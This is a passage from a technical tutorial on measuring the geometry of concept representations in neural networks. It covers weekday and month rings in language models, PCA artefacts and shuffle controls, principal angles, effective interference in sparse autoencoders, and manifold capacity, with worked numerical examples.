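The maximum is over directions v and offsets c, and they set ε to 0.1. A high index suggests that part of the feature is often switched off. Suppose two features never occur together, and each is active half the time and lies on its own axis. A band along either axis then contains half of the points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band lies along the edge and contains about 22% of them.

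Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of SAE atoms from GPT-2 by a combination of the two indices. The weekday group came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The indices can therefore narrow a search, although the researchers were unsure whether other high-scoring groups were meaningful features they had failed to interpret.

Neither index tests for continuity. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon have a mixture index of about 29%, because a narrow band contains at most two of them. Their separability index is also high, since knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible days. So seven yes-or-no features arranged in a ring would score much like a continuous circle.

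Whichever description is right, the feature can still behave linearly in Olah's sense. As the feature weakens, each point on the manifold moves along a ray towards a common zero point, so a change of meaning must be a change of angle. A linear probe for Tuesday still works, because Tuesday is one fixed ray. Olah described such a feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Investigators should rescale activations to the same length before fitting, as Modell and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake differences in intensity for differences in value.

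### Whether anything lies between the points

Engels and colleagues' results with "very early" and "very late" prompts appeared to meet Olah's criterion for a continuous feature, that in-between meanings have in-between activations. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test with better controls in Llama 3.1 8B, and the weekday ring did poorly.

They combined 22 clock hours with the seven days. Early hours shifted the weekday activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally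 large push along an out-of-plane "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about the day fills the gaps in the ring, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's ray instead of around the ring. When the sentence was evenly split between days, the activation's distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence was certain about one day. This looks like the scaling with intensity that Olah describes.

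Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days and stronger between them. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that networks produce naturally, so the pattern suggests the gaps between days are off-manifold. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that the model's output scores for weekday names explain part of the pattern.

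For weekdays, seven ordered points are now a better description than a continuous ring. This fits the original data, in which Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. It also fits the theory of Modell and colleagues if the concept has only seven values. The result doesn't carry over to years or colours, which have many more values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts to future work.

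### Curves and rings that PCA creates

PCA turns a random walk in thousands of dimensions into an arc, even though every step goes in a new random direction. At a fraction t of the way through a long walk, the position is close to a multiple of cos(πt) on the first component and of cos(2πt) on the second. Because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting one component against the other gives a parabola. The two components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance. Finding the same arc for ages therefore shows only that neighbouring ages have similar activations.

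Whenever the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence, the principal components are waves or close to it. Konstantin (2012) showed this in a blog post by applying PCA to 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one vector, which produced sine and cosine waves. Shinn (2023) warned neuroscientists about this in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Hanson (2024), in *Notes*, extends the warning to anyone whose data may be shifted in space or time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, add that PCA optimises a particular statistical property, which needn't agree with the most intuitive explanation.

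Rings are just as easy to produce. Suppose each weekday is a unit vector, with a dot product of 0.1 between neighbouring days and 0 between all others. Neighbours are then 1.34 apart and all other pairs are 1.41 apart, so all the days are almost equally far apart. Yet the first two principal components show a perfect heptagon in calendar order. This picture is misleading, because the plane holds only 39% of the variance, compared with 33% for seven unrelated days, and Thursday is only 1.05 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, compared with 2.25 times on a real circle. Any plot of a ring should therefore include its share of the variance and the distances in the full space.

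### Controls

Shuffling the labels shows how good a result the procedure produces by chance. This means assigning the values to the prompts at random, repeating every step from the centroids onwards, and doing both perhaps 1,000 times. The conclusion depends on which structure the shuffle destroys. In recordings from monkeys, *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace* used three shuffles, which permuted neurons, times, or both, 1,000 times each. The researchers then compared the variance that PCA explained with the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

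For a concept manifold, shuffling the prompts tests whether the centroids differ, and reordering the centroids tests whether their order matters. Seven days have only 360 distinct orders around a ring, so an investigator can check them all. Using distances in the full activation space, Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest closed route through their seven centroids follows calendar order. The nearly equidistant weekdays above would also pass this test, so it is evidence that the days are in order but not that they form a circle. For an open curve, even a random walk would pass a shuffle test, so a better baseline is a set of random walks with the same number of steps.

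Held-out prompts test whether the fit generalises. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They fitted the weekday plane to a third of the excerpts and tested it on the rest, where activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 ring radii, although neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, because most of it had come from context, which shifted all seven days together. Without these matched versions, the scatter could have been mistaken for activations that fill the gaps between days. For concepts with many values, it also helps to hold out some of the values, for example by fitting the curve to even years and measuring how far the odd years lie from it.

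Comparing the trained model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights, can reveal errors that shuffling the labels misses. For example, the false month ring would fit the true labels much better than shuffled ones, because the overlap between the questions follows the real calendar. But the ring would probably also appear in the untrained copy, which would show that the questions were enough to produce it. If a ring appears only after training, the model has learned something about the order of the months, though perhaps only which month names occur together in text.

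## Measuring how far two concepts share dimensions

The principal components an investigator keeps when fitting a concept's manifold also describe its span. Comparing the spans of two concepts requires more than one angle, because two six-dimensional spans can nearly coincide in some directions and be perpendicular in others. The standard tool is a list of principal angles, which Jordan introduced in 1875, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019).

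### Principal angles

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one span and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each vector must also be perpendicular to the first vector chosen from its own span. Later angles are defined the same way, with each new vector perpendicular to all those already chosen from its span, until there are as many angles as dimensions in the smaller span.

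The calculation has three steps:

1. For each concept, subtract the mean of the centroids and keep the k leading principal components. Make them the columns of a matrix, U for the first concept and V for the second.
2. Compute UᵀV. Its k × k entries are the dot products between the two sets of components.
3. Find the singular values of this matrix. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

This works because any unit vector in the first span can be written as Us, and any unit vector in the second as Vt, where s and t are also unit vectors. The cosine of the angle between them is sᵀ(UᵀV)t, and its largest value is by definition the largest singular value of UᵀV. Choosing different perpendicular axes for either span does not change the singular values.

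The number of principal angles equal to zero is the number of dimensions in which the two spans intersect. If none are zero, the spans are linearly independent, and a linear readout can recover each concept's contribution to an activation. However, the readout multiplies noise by up to 1/sin θ₁, where θ₁ is the smallest angle. This factor is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees. If an angle is zero, no linear readout can separate the two concepts' contributions along the shared direction.

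### The overlap score and its chance level

The overlap score is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k.

It is 0 for perpendicular spans and 1 for identical ones. The sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, so it can be computed without finding the angles first.

A single score loses information that the full list of principal angles keeps. Two planes with angles of 0 and 90 degrees score 0.5, as do two planes with angles of 45 and 45 degrees. A linear readout can fully separate the concepts only in the second case, because the planes in the first share an axis. *On angles, projections and iterations* (2020) notes that the full list fixes the relative position of two subspaces, up to a rotation of both together. Researchers should report the list alongside the score.

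Even unrelated spans overlap a little. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so each averages 1/d for a random vector. The squared length of the vector's projection onto a k-dimensional span therefore averages k/d, which is also the expected overlap score of two random k-dimensional spans. For k = 6 and d = 4,096, the expected score is 0.0015, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, and the smallest of the six angles between the spans is typically about 86 degrees.

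### Why real activations need their own baseline

The k/d figure assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations are anisotropic: they vary much more in some directions than in others, and two unrelated concepts will often both use the high-variance directions. Suppose 20 of the 4,096 dimensions hold half the variance. Two six-dimensional spans drawn from this distribution have an expected score of about 0.065, more than forty times the k/d figure. An investigator who measured a score of 0.05 and compared it with the k/d figure of 0.0015 would report strong sharing, even though the two concepts overlap less than unrelated concepts do on average.

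Comparing the measured overlap with that of random dimensions helps show whether it differs from chance. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded neurons in two monkeys as the animals prepared and then made arm movements. They compared the ten leading components of each phase with random sets of ten dimensions drawn from the covariance of the data. The two phases overlapped less than the random sets did, so having many dimensions did not fully explain why the phases were nearly perpendicular.

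To apply the same procedure to two concepts in a language model, the investigator draws k random vectors with the covariance of the activations and converts them to perpendicular unit vectors, which define a span. The investigator then creates a second span the same way and computes the overlap score of the two. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how often unrelated spans would score as high as the spans of the two concepts.

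The covariance should come from a broad sample of text at the same layer. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* instead pooled only the two sets of activity under comparison, which tests whether they share more or less than random spans within their combined activity would. If two concepts evenly fill perpendicular six-dimensional spans, their pooled activations fill 12 dimensions, and random six-dimensional spans within those 12 have an expected score of 6/12 = 0.5. Against that baseline, even a score of 0.3 would look like unusually little sharing.

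Failing to subtract the mean is a common source of false overlap. Most activations in a layer may share a large mean component, and if two six-dimensional spans both contain its direction, that direction alone adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to their overlap score.

The overlap score also treats every dimension of a span as equally important. Elsayed and colleagues used an alignment index that weights them by variance:

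alignment of A with B = (variance of A inside the span of B) / (variance of A inside its own span).

Suppose one direction holds 90% of concept A's variance and five others hold the rest. If concept B's span contains only the first of these six directions, the overlap score is 0.17 but the alignment index is 0.9. The index can change when A and B swap roles. It also depends on how many components are kept. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* points out that keeping as many components as there are neurons always gives an index of 1.

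### Two circles that share an axis

Suppose that two concepts are angles, a and b, each on a circle of radius 1 in three-dimensional space. The activation is the sum of one point from each circle:

x = (cos a, sin a, 0) + (cos b, 0, sin b) = (cos a + cos b, sin a, sin b).

This example resembles the earlier one with weekdays and months, but the angles are continuous. The columns of U are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and those of V are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The product UᵀV has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 1 and 0. The principal angles are therefore 0 and 90 degrees, and the overlap score is 0.5.

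That is the lowest score two planes can have in three dimensions, because they always share a line. Two random planes score 2/3 on average.

As with the weekdays, projecting x onto the first plane usually gives the wrong value for a. The projection is (cos a + cos b, sin a). If a is 60 degrees, the angle of the projection matches a only when b is 90 or 270 degrees. The angle is 30 degrees when b is 0 degrees and 120 degrees when b is 180 degrees.

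Knowing both circles again resolves most of the ambiguity. The second coordinate gives sin a, which leaves two candidates, a and 180° − a. The third coordinate does the same for b. Usually only one of the four combinations has cosines that add up to the first coordinate. For a = 60° and b = 0°, the activation is (1.5, 0.87, 0). The candidates for a are 60° and 120°, with cosines 0.5 and −0.5, and the candidates for b are 0° and 180°, with cosines 1 and −1. Only 0.5 + 1 gives 1.5, so a must be 60° and b must be 0°.

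Some pairs of angles can't be recovered from the activation. Replacing a with 180° − a and b with 180° − b changes only the sign of the first coordinate, so the two pairs give the same activation when that coordinate is 0. For example, (60°, 120°) and (120°, 60°) both give (0, 0.87, 0.87). These ambiguous pairs lie on curves within the two-dimensional set of all pairs, so independent random angles would almost never produce one exactly.

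Near matches are more common than exact ones. About 6% of random pairs have a first coordinate between −0.05 and 0.05, so each one's activation is within 0.1 of its mirror pair's. Noise of that size could lead an investigator to mistake one pair for the other.

Two concepts can therefore share dimensions without losing information. Whether information is lost depends on the shapes of the manifolds as well as their spans. If each concept also varies in intensity, the radii of the circles change from input to input. The spans and the overlap score stay the same, but there are now four unknowns and only three coordinates. The point (0, 0.87, 0.87) is compatible with every value of a between 0 and 180 degrees.

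### Why geometry isn't enough

The directions for "knitting pattern" and "chess opening" might have a cosine of 0.5. If no text is about both, neither feature ever changes the other's strength. Principal angles can't reflect this because they depend only on the subspaces the directions span.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, defined a measure that combines the geometry with how a model uses its features. It applies to any method that rebuilds activations as a sum of directions d_i with strengths z_i, such as an SAE. The effective interference between features i and j is

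I_ij = (d_i · d_j) E[z_i z_j] = ρ_ij π_ij M_ij.

E denotes an average over inputs. When the feature directions have length 1, ρ_ij is the cosine of the angle between them. π_ij is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M_ij is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If the features are never active together, I_ij is 0 whatever the value of ρ_ij.

The formula comes from the squared length of the reconstruction, whose average is the sum of each feature's separate contribution plus 2I_ij for every pair. A positive I_ij lengthens the reconstruction and a negative one shortens it. Costa and Tolooshams call these cases constructive and destructive, but these terms don't mean that the interaction helps or harms the model.

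The three factors are worth reporting separately. For example, two pairs of features might each have a cosine of 0.2. The first pair is active together on 10% of tokens with an average product of 1, and the second is active together on 0.1% of tokens with an average product of 100. Both pairs have an effective interference of 0.02, but someone reading the second pair will see rare, large errors.

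Averaging can also hide interference. For whole manifolds, the natural counterpart of I_ij is the average dot product of the two contributions. In the two-circle example, this is the average of cos a cos b, which is 0 when the angles are independent and uniformly distributed, even though projection gives the wrong value of a on almost every input. Costa and Tolooshams therefore also total the positive and negative interactions separately, as shares of the reconstruction's squared length. For the two circles, these shares are about +20% and −20%.

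An effective interference of 0 also doesn't make a raw projection a reliable detector. When a text about chess has a "chess opening" strength of 2, its projection onto the "knitting pattern" direction is 1. The effective interference is 0 only because the knitting feature has already been identified as off. Anyone who uses a raw projection as a detector, or adds a feature's direction to an activation to steer the model, still needs to check the cosine.

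### What happens in trained SAEs

Costa and Tolooshams asked how the design of an SAE affects this interference. In the most constrained design, each atom has length 1, the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary, and there is no bias. Suppose that two atoms have a cosine of 0.5 and the input is exactly the first atom. The encoder gives them values of 1 and 0.5, so the reconstruction contains an unwanted half of the second atom. Training can reduce this error by turning the atoms apart. For a gradient step of size η on an input that activates only these two atoms, the new cosine is approximately

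ρ_ij (1 − 2η ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖²).

Inputs that activate only one of the two atoms create no pressure to separate them. Training should therefore separate atoms that are often active together and leave other overlaps unchanged.

Looser designs can also use a bias to subtract the average interference, or a separate scale for each encoder direction to shrink readings that are too high on average. Giving the encoder its own directions allows atoms to overlap without disturbing each other's values. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) have a cosine of 0.5, but the encoder direction (1, −0.58) has a dot product of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. A single encoder can only approximate this across a whole dictionary, because each combination of active atoms requires different encoder directions.

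To test these predictions, they trained four common types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms for 768-dimensional activations, with about 40 atoms active per token. During training, the cosine overlap between atoms across the whole dictionary rose while effective interference fell from its peak, so tracking only the cosines would have given the wrong trend for interference.

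In the constrained design, the pairs with the strongest joint activity were nearly perpendicular, while in the looser designs many kept positive cosines. When the encoder had its own directions, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, and 15–25% remained after they partly cancelled. These SAEs also reconstructed activations better. For SAEs that keep only the k largest values, the unexplained variance fell from 11.8% in the constrained design to 8.3%. High effective interference is therefore not evidence of a bad SAE. The same patterns appeared in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits and in publicly released SAEs for the open language models Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

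The measure is less reliable for individual pairs. If 40 of 16,384 atoms are active per token, an average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million, or about 12 times in the two-million-token test set. The dictionaries also changed with the random starting point. In SAEs that keep only the k largest values, only 9% of atoms had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9 in another training run. The interference between two atoms therefore describes one SAE and may not describe the network it was trained on.

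### Entropic measures for generative models

Spans describe a manifold as a whole, but two curved manifolds can cross at different angles in different places. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, measured this local overlap in generative models, whose decoder turns a list of latent variables into data such as an image. Varying one latent variable while holding the others fixed traces a curve through the data space. If φ is the angle at which the curves of two latent variables cross, their pairwise measure reduces to

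mutual information = −E[log sin φ].

The pairwise measure is 0 if the curves cross at right angles everywhere and 0.69 if they always cross at 30 degrees, and it grows without limit as they become parallel. Another measure, manifold entropy, is based on the average logarithm of how fast the output moves along a curve, so it can be used to rank latent variables by their effect on the data. A third measure, total correlation, extends the pairwise measure to all latent variables at once.

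If we treat a and b in the two-circle example as latent variables, the pairwise measure averages 0.22. The curves cross at right angles when a is 0 but become parallel when both angles are 90 degrees, where small changes in a and b move the activation in the same direction. The overlap score of 0.5 doesn't show that the curves become parallel. But the local measure doesn't show that (60°, 120°) and (120°, 60°) give the same activation, because the curves cross there at 41 degrees, which is not close to parallel.

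Galperin and Köthe tested their measures on points near a ten-dimensional torus in 20 dimensions, where the correct latent variables were ten angles and ten radii. A model trained only to match the data distribution didn't recover these variables, but an identical model with an added penalty on total correlation did. On images of handwritten digits, an architecture that processes coarse and fine detail separately had a total correlation of about 0.5, compared with 1.9 for a more standard architecture.

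These measures need a decoder. People studying a language model's activations usually don't have one, although fitted manifolds could serve as one. A low value also doesn't show that a model has found the true factors behind the data.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Principal angles | How many dimensions two spans have in common, and whether a linear readout can separate the concepts | Whether the concepts are ever active together, or whether a non-linear readout could separate them |
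| Overlap score | Whether two spans overlap more than unrelated spans, given a suitable baseline | Whether the overlap is one common axis or a slight tilt in every direction |
| Alignment index | How much of one concept's variance lies in the other's span | Sharing in directions with little variance |
| Effective interference | How much two features interact on real inputs, and whether the interaction is frequent or strong | False readings of an inactive feature by raw projection, or effects on the model's output |
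| Manifold mutual information | Whether changes in two latent variables move the data in similar directions | Collisions between distant parts of the manifolds |

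## Measuring whether classes can be separated

Principal angles suit concepts whose contributions add up within one activation. When each activation belongs to a single class, as in a dataset of cats and dogs, two classes can span the same subspace and still lie far apart within it. We then need to measure whether a boundary can separate the two sets of points. The usual measure is manifold capacity, the largest number of classes per dimension that a flat boundary can still split into two randomly chosen groups.

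### Two points per dimension

The theory starts with single points. Suppose a layer has N dimensions and P activations, and each activation gets a random label of +1 or −1. A flat boundary through the origin separates them if some weight vector w has a positive dot product with every activation labelled +1 and a negative one with every activation labelled −1. Cover's counting theorem gives the number of labellings, out of 2^P, that such a boundary can separate:

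2 Σ C(P − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1,

where C is the binomial coefficient. For four points in a plane, this is 2(1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The theorem requires only that every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent, so it doesn't matter how close together the points are.

When P = 2N, the boundary can separate exactly half of the labellings, and this fraction drops sharply as P passes 2N. In 100 dimensions, a boundary can separate over 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 250. The capacity for points is therefore two per dimension.

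In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 7,000 examples, including a meaningless one, so only its accuracy on held-out examples is evidence that the layer represents the classes.

### From points to class manifolds

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaces each point with a class manifold that must lie entirely on one side of the boundary. The capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which a boundary can separate most random labellings of P manifolds in N dimensions.

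If the manifolds shrink to points, α is 2. If each manifold is instead an unbounded flat subspace with D dimensions, the vector w must be at right angles to all PD directions in which the classes extend, which leaves N − PD dimensions for separating the P centres. At two centres per dimension, P = 2(N − PD), so α = 1/(D + 1/2). Finite manifolds fall between these limits.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, solved some of the cases in between. For line segments,

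1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R,

where R is half the segment's length divided by the distance from the origin to its centre. At R = 1, α is 1, because the two ends of a segment behave like unrelated points and P segments are as hard to separate as 2P points. For D-dimensional balls of radius 1, α is 2/(D + 1).

If two points are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is every point on the line segment between them. Separating classes with a flat boundary is therefore the same as separating their convex hulls, the smallest shapes without dents or holes that contain them. A ring has the same capacity as a filled disc, so capacity can't show whether a manifold is curved or has gaps.

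### Anchor points, radius and dimension

Real classes are not balls, but Chung and colleagues found that a ball of the right radius and dimension is usually a good substitute. To find these two numbers, they looked at which parts of a class affect the boundary. The boundary with the widest margin has a weight vector of the form

w = Σ λ_i y_i x̃_i, summed over the classes,

where y_i is the label of class i, λ_i is zero or positive, and x̃_i is a single point in the convex hull of that class. This point is the anchor point. Replacing every class by its anchor point would give the same boundary.

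A class has many possible anchor points, because the relevant part of it depends on the positions and labels of the other classes. For example, the point that matters when separating vases from cabbages may be irrelevant when separating vases from birdhouses. The radius and dimension summarise how the anchor points vary:

R_M² = average of ‖s‖², and D_M = average of (t · ŝ)².

Here s is the anchor point's position relative to the class centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin, and ŝ is s scaled to length 1. The vector t has D entries drawn from a standard normal distribution and represents the influence of the other classes.

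For a small ball, s points opposite to t, so (t · ŝ)² equals ‖t‖², which averages D. For a long, thin class, the anchor points mostly lie near the ends of the long axis, and D_M is much smaller than D. Chung and colleagues describe a 200-dimensional ellipsoid with ten radii of length r and 190 of length 0.1r. Its D_M is about 14 when r is below 0.3 and approaches 200 as r grows, because the short axes also begin to constrain the boundary. Unlike intrinsic dimension, D_M therefore depends on a class's size as well as its shape.

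Researchers usually report a third number, the centre correlation, which is the average absolute correlation between pairs of class centres.

### A worked example

Suppose that every class is a ball with radius 0.5 and dimension 4. The point of the ball nearest the boundary is closer to it than the centre is by about R√D, which here is 1. Separating the balls is therefore like separating their centres with a margin to spare. For points with a required margin κ, the capacity α₀ is given by

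1/α₀(κ) = (1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. At κ = 0 this gives the familiar capacity of 2. The approximation for high-dimensional manifolds is

α ≈ α₀(R√D / √(1 + R²)).

The denominator accounts for anchor points being further from the origin than the centres are.

For D = 4, κ is 1/1.118 = 0.894, so 1/α is 1.8 × 0.814 + 0.894 × 0.267 = 1.71 and α is 0.59. For D = 16, κ doubles to 1.789 and α falls to 0.24. A layer with 1,000 dimensions could separate about 590 classes when D = 4 and 240 when D = 16, compared with 2,000 single points.

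Chung and colleagues consider the approximation adequate for dimensions of about five or more, so D = 4 is borderline. Their exact formula for balls gives 0.66 at D = 4 and 0.25 at D = 16, so the approximation is too low by 11% and 5%.

### Measuring capacity from activations

An investigator can measure capacity without any of this theory:

1. Collect the same number of activations, M, for each of P classes.
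2. Project all of them onto n random directions.
3. Give each class a random label and check whether a flat boundary separates the two groups. Repeat with new labels and directions.
4. Find the n at which about half of the attempts succeed. This is the critical dimension, and α is P divided by it.

The measured α depends on M, the number of activations per class. If the activations had no class structure, separating P classes would be as hard as separating PM unrelated points, so α would be 2/M. With 50 classes and 50 activations each, the critical dimension would be 1,250 and α would be 0.04. This floor falls as M grows, so comparisons between layers or models are fair only if they use the same M or divide each α by 2/M. Shuffling the activations among the classes and measuring α again checks the floor directly.

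Most published studies instead calculate capacity from the anchor points, which is faster and also gives the radius and dimension. Both methods average over random groupings, so a high capacity doesn't guarantee that a boundary can separate a particular pair of classes. Checking that requires training a classifier on the pair and testing it on held-out examples.

### What the first layer-by-layer studies found

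In work published around 2020, researchers first applied these measures to deep networks to test whether classes become easier to separate from one layer to the next. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, 2020) measured 50 classes of photographs in the image classifier AlexNet, using the highest-scoring tenth of each class, or about 100 images. Between the pixels and the last feature layer, the average dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8.

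With a starting dimension of 80 and a starting radius of 1.4, the ball approximation gives a capacity of 0.019 for the pixels, which is about the floor of 2/100, and 0.11 for the last feature layer. The fall in dimension alone would have raised capacity by a factor of 3.8, and the fall in radius alone by a factor of 1.7. This fits Cohen and colleagues' view that lower dimension was the main cause. Capacity barely improved in an untrained copy of the network, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

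In speech networks, training separated the classes needed for the task. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of 50 words, each spoken by 50 people. In a network trained to recognise words, the words became more separable in later layers while the speakers did not. Words did not become more separable in the same architecture trained to recognise speakers. Classes that were not training targets could also become separable. Deep Speech 2, which learns to output individual characters, also separated whole words, and in its final layers it separated them much better than phonemes.

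Whether a language model's later layers separate classes better depends on the token measured, so any such claim should specify the token. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) examined BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, using 50 occurrences each of 80 common words and 33 parts of speech. It reported that when the word was masked, capacity rose through the layers for both kinds of class as the model predicted the missing word. When the word was visible, capacity was highest at the start and then fell, because context made occurrences of the same word less alike.

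### Correlated classes and the GLUE measures

The original theory assumes that classes have unrelated positions and orientations. In real networks, all the centres may share a large common component. This would not change how separable single points are, but it would make the radius of extended classes misleading. If the centres have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.75, each centre has a shared component of length 0.87 (√0.75) and, at right angles to it, its own component of length 0.5 (√(1 − 0.75)). The shared component does not help separate randomly labelled classes, so a radius of 0.5 has the same effect as a radius of 1 would with unrelated centres. For four-dimensional balls, this lowers the exact capacity from 0.66 to 0.40.

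Classes can be easier to separate when they vary along the same directions. If 100 classes each extend without limit in four directions unrelated to those of the other classes, a linear boundary has to run parallel to all 400 directions. If they all extend in the same four, it has to run parallel to only those four. Sharing directions is still a problem for reading several concepts from one activation.

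A newer framework, Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE), handles both effects by choosing all the anchor points jointly. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give its formula for capacity. For a random labelling and a random normal vector t in the full space:

1. Choose one point from the convex hull of each class and reverse the sign of those labelled −1.
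2. Form the cone of all sums of these points with non-negative weights, and project t onto it.
3. Choose the points that make the projection as long as possible. These are the anchor points.

The average squared length of the projection, divided by P, is 1/α. If each class is a single point and the points are at right angles, the projection keeps each of the P coordinates of t only if that coordinate has the right sign. Each coordinate then contributes 1/2 to the squared length on average, so 1/α is 1/2 and the capacity is again 2. With larger classes, there are more choices in the third step, which lengthens the projection and lowers the capacity.

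GLUE also splits the relationships between classes into centre alignment, axis alignment (whether classes vary in the same directions) and centre–axis alignment (whether one class varies towards the centre of another). Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, summarise the geometry as

α = Ψ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R and D are GLUE's versions of radius and dimension, and Ψ is a number between 0 and 1 called utility. As classes shrink to points, 1/R² grows without limit but capacity does not, so Ψ must fall towards 0. Low utility is a sign that the network has compressed its classes far more than separating them requires.

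### Changes during training

The geometry can keep changing after accuracy levels off. In the 2025 study, Chou and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy levelled off early, but the GLUE measures went through four stages. The classes first became compact, then more aligned with one another, then less aligned. Finally, their centres moved further out of alignment. The published plot rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1, so it shows the order of these changes but not their size.

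The same study found that recurrent networks with different initial connections reached nearly the same capacity. In some networks the class manifolds had a larger radius and a smaller dimension, and in others the reverse was true. Two layers with equal capacity may therefore represent their classes differently.

Capacity has also helped to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but improves on test data only much later, and suddenly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that the representation was already improving while the final linear layer was still fitting the training examples. The tasks were modular addition, combining permutations, and finding the parity of three hidden bits. About 20–80% of the critical dimension's total fall on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. This is evidence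 against one account of grokking, that the network barely changes its representation until test accuracy starts to improve. If that account were strictly true, the critical dimension would have stayed flat until then.

They also re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits. The training setup used 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and multiplied the initial weights by more than four. During the apparent delay, the critical dimension rose and a newly trained linear probe became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. With standard training, the delay and these changes disappeared. The final test accuracy was only about 80%, while a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reaches nearly 98% on the same task. Comparing a probe with the model's own output helps show whether a failure lies in the representation or in the layer that reads it.

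### What capacity leaves out

Capacity measures only linear separation, so it registers the same failure for the concentric rings described earlier as for classes that really intersect.

Capacity also treats everything other than the class label as variation within a class, including other concepts. The weekday and month circles in three dimensions, which share the second axis, show why this matters. If the classes are weekdays, the "Tuesday" class is the month circle shifted so that its centre is at (0.62, 0.78, 0), and the "Sunday" class is the same circle centred at (0.62, −0.78, 0). Both circles have radius 1 and their centres are only 1.56 apart, so their hulls intersect and no flat boundary can separate them. A capacity calculation would detect this failure, but it would not identify the month as the cause or show that a non-linear readout can usually still recover the day. When several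 concepts are active together, it is better to start with the measures of shared dimensions.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Checking each activation's nearest neighbours can detect classes that are separable only by a curved boundary. The simplest score is the share of the k nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. It is 0 when the classes are locally pure and equals the share of other-class points in the sample when they are completely mixed.

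The soft nearest neighbour loss does the same without a fixed k:

loss = −average over i of log(A_i / B_i).

A_i is the sum of exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) over all other activations j in the same class as i, and B_i is the same sum over all other activations of any class. The ratio A_i/B_i is the probability of picking a same-class neighbour when closer points are more likely to be picked. Suppose an activation has one same-class neighbour at distance 1 and one other-class neighbour at distance 2. With T = 1, the ratio is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. With T = 10, more distant points count for more, so the ratio falls to 0.57 and the loss rises to 0.55. A loss therefore can't be interpreted without knowing T, and it is best to report the loss at several values of T, along with the result for shuffled labels.

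If we now place 20 evenly spaced points on each of two rings, with radii 1 and 3, neighbours on the outer ring are 0.94 apart and the rings are 2 apart. Every point's four nearest neighbours are therefore in its own class, and the mixing score is 0. Since a flat boundary also fails to separate the rings, the classes are disjoint but not linearly separable. This test needs a dense enough sample. If the outer ring had only four points, they would be 4.24 apart, and their nearest neighbours could all be on the inner ring.

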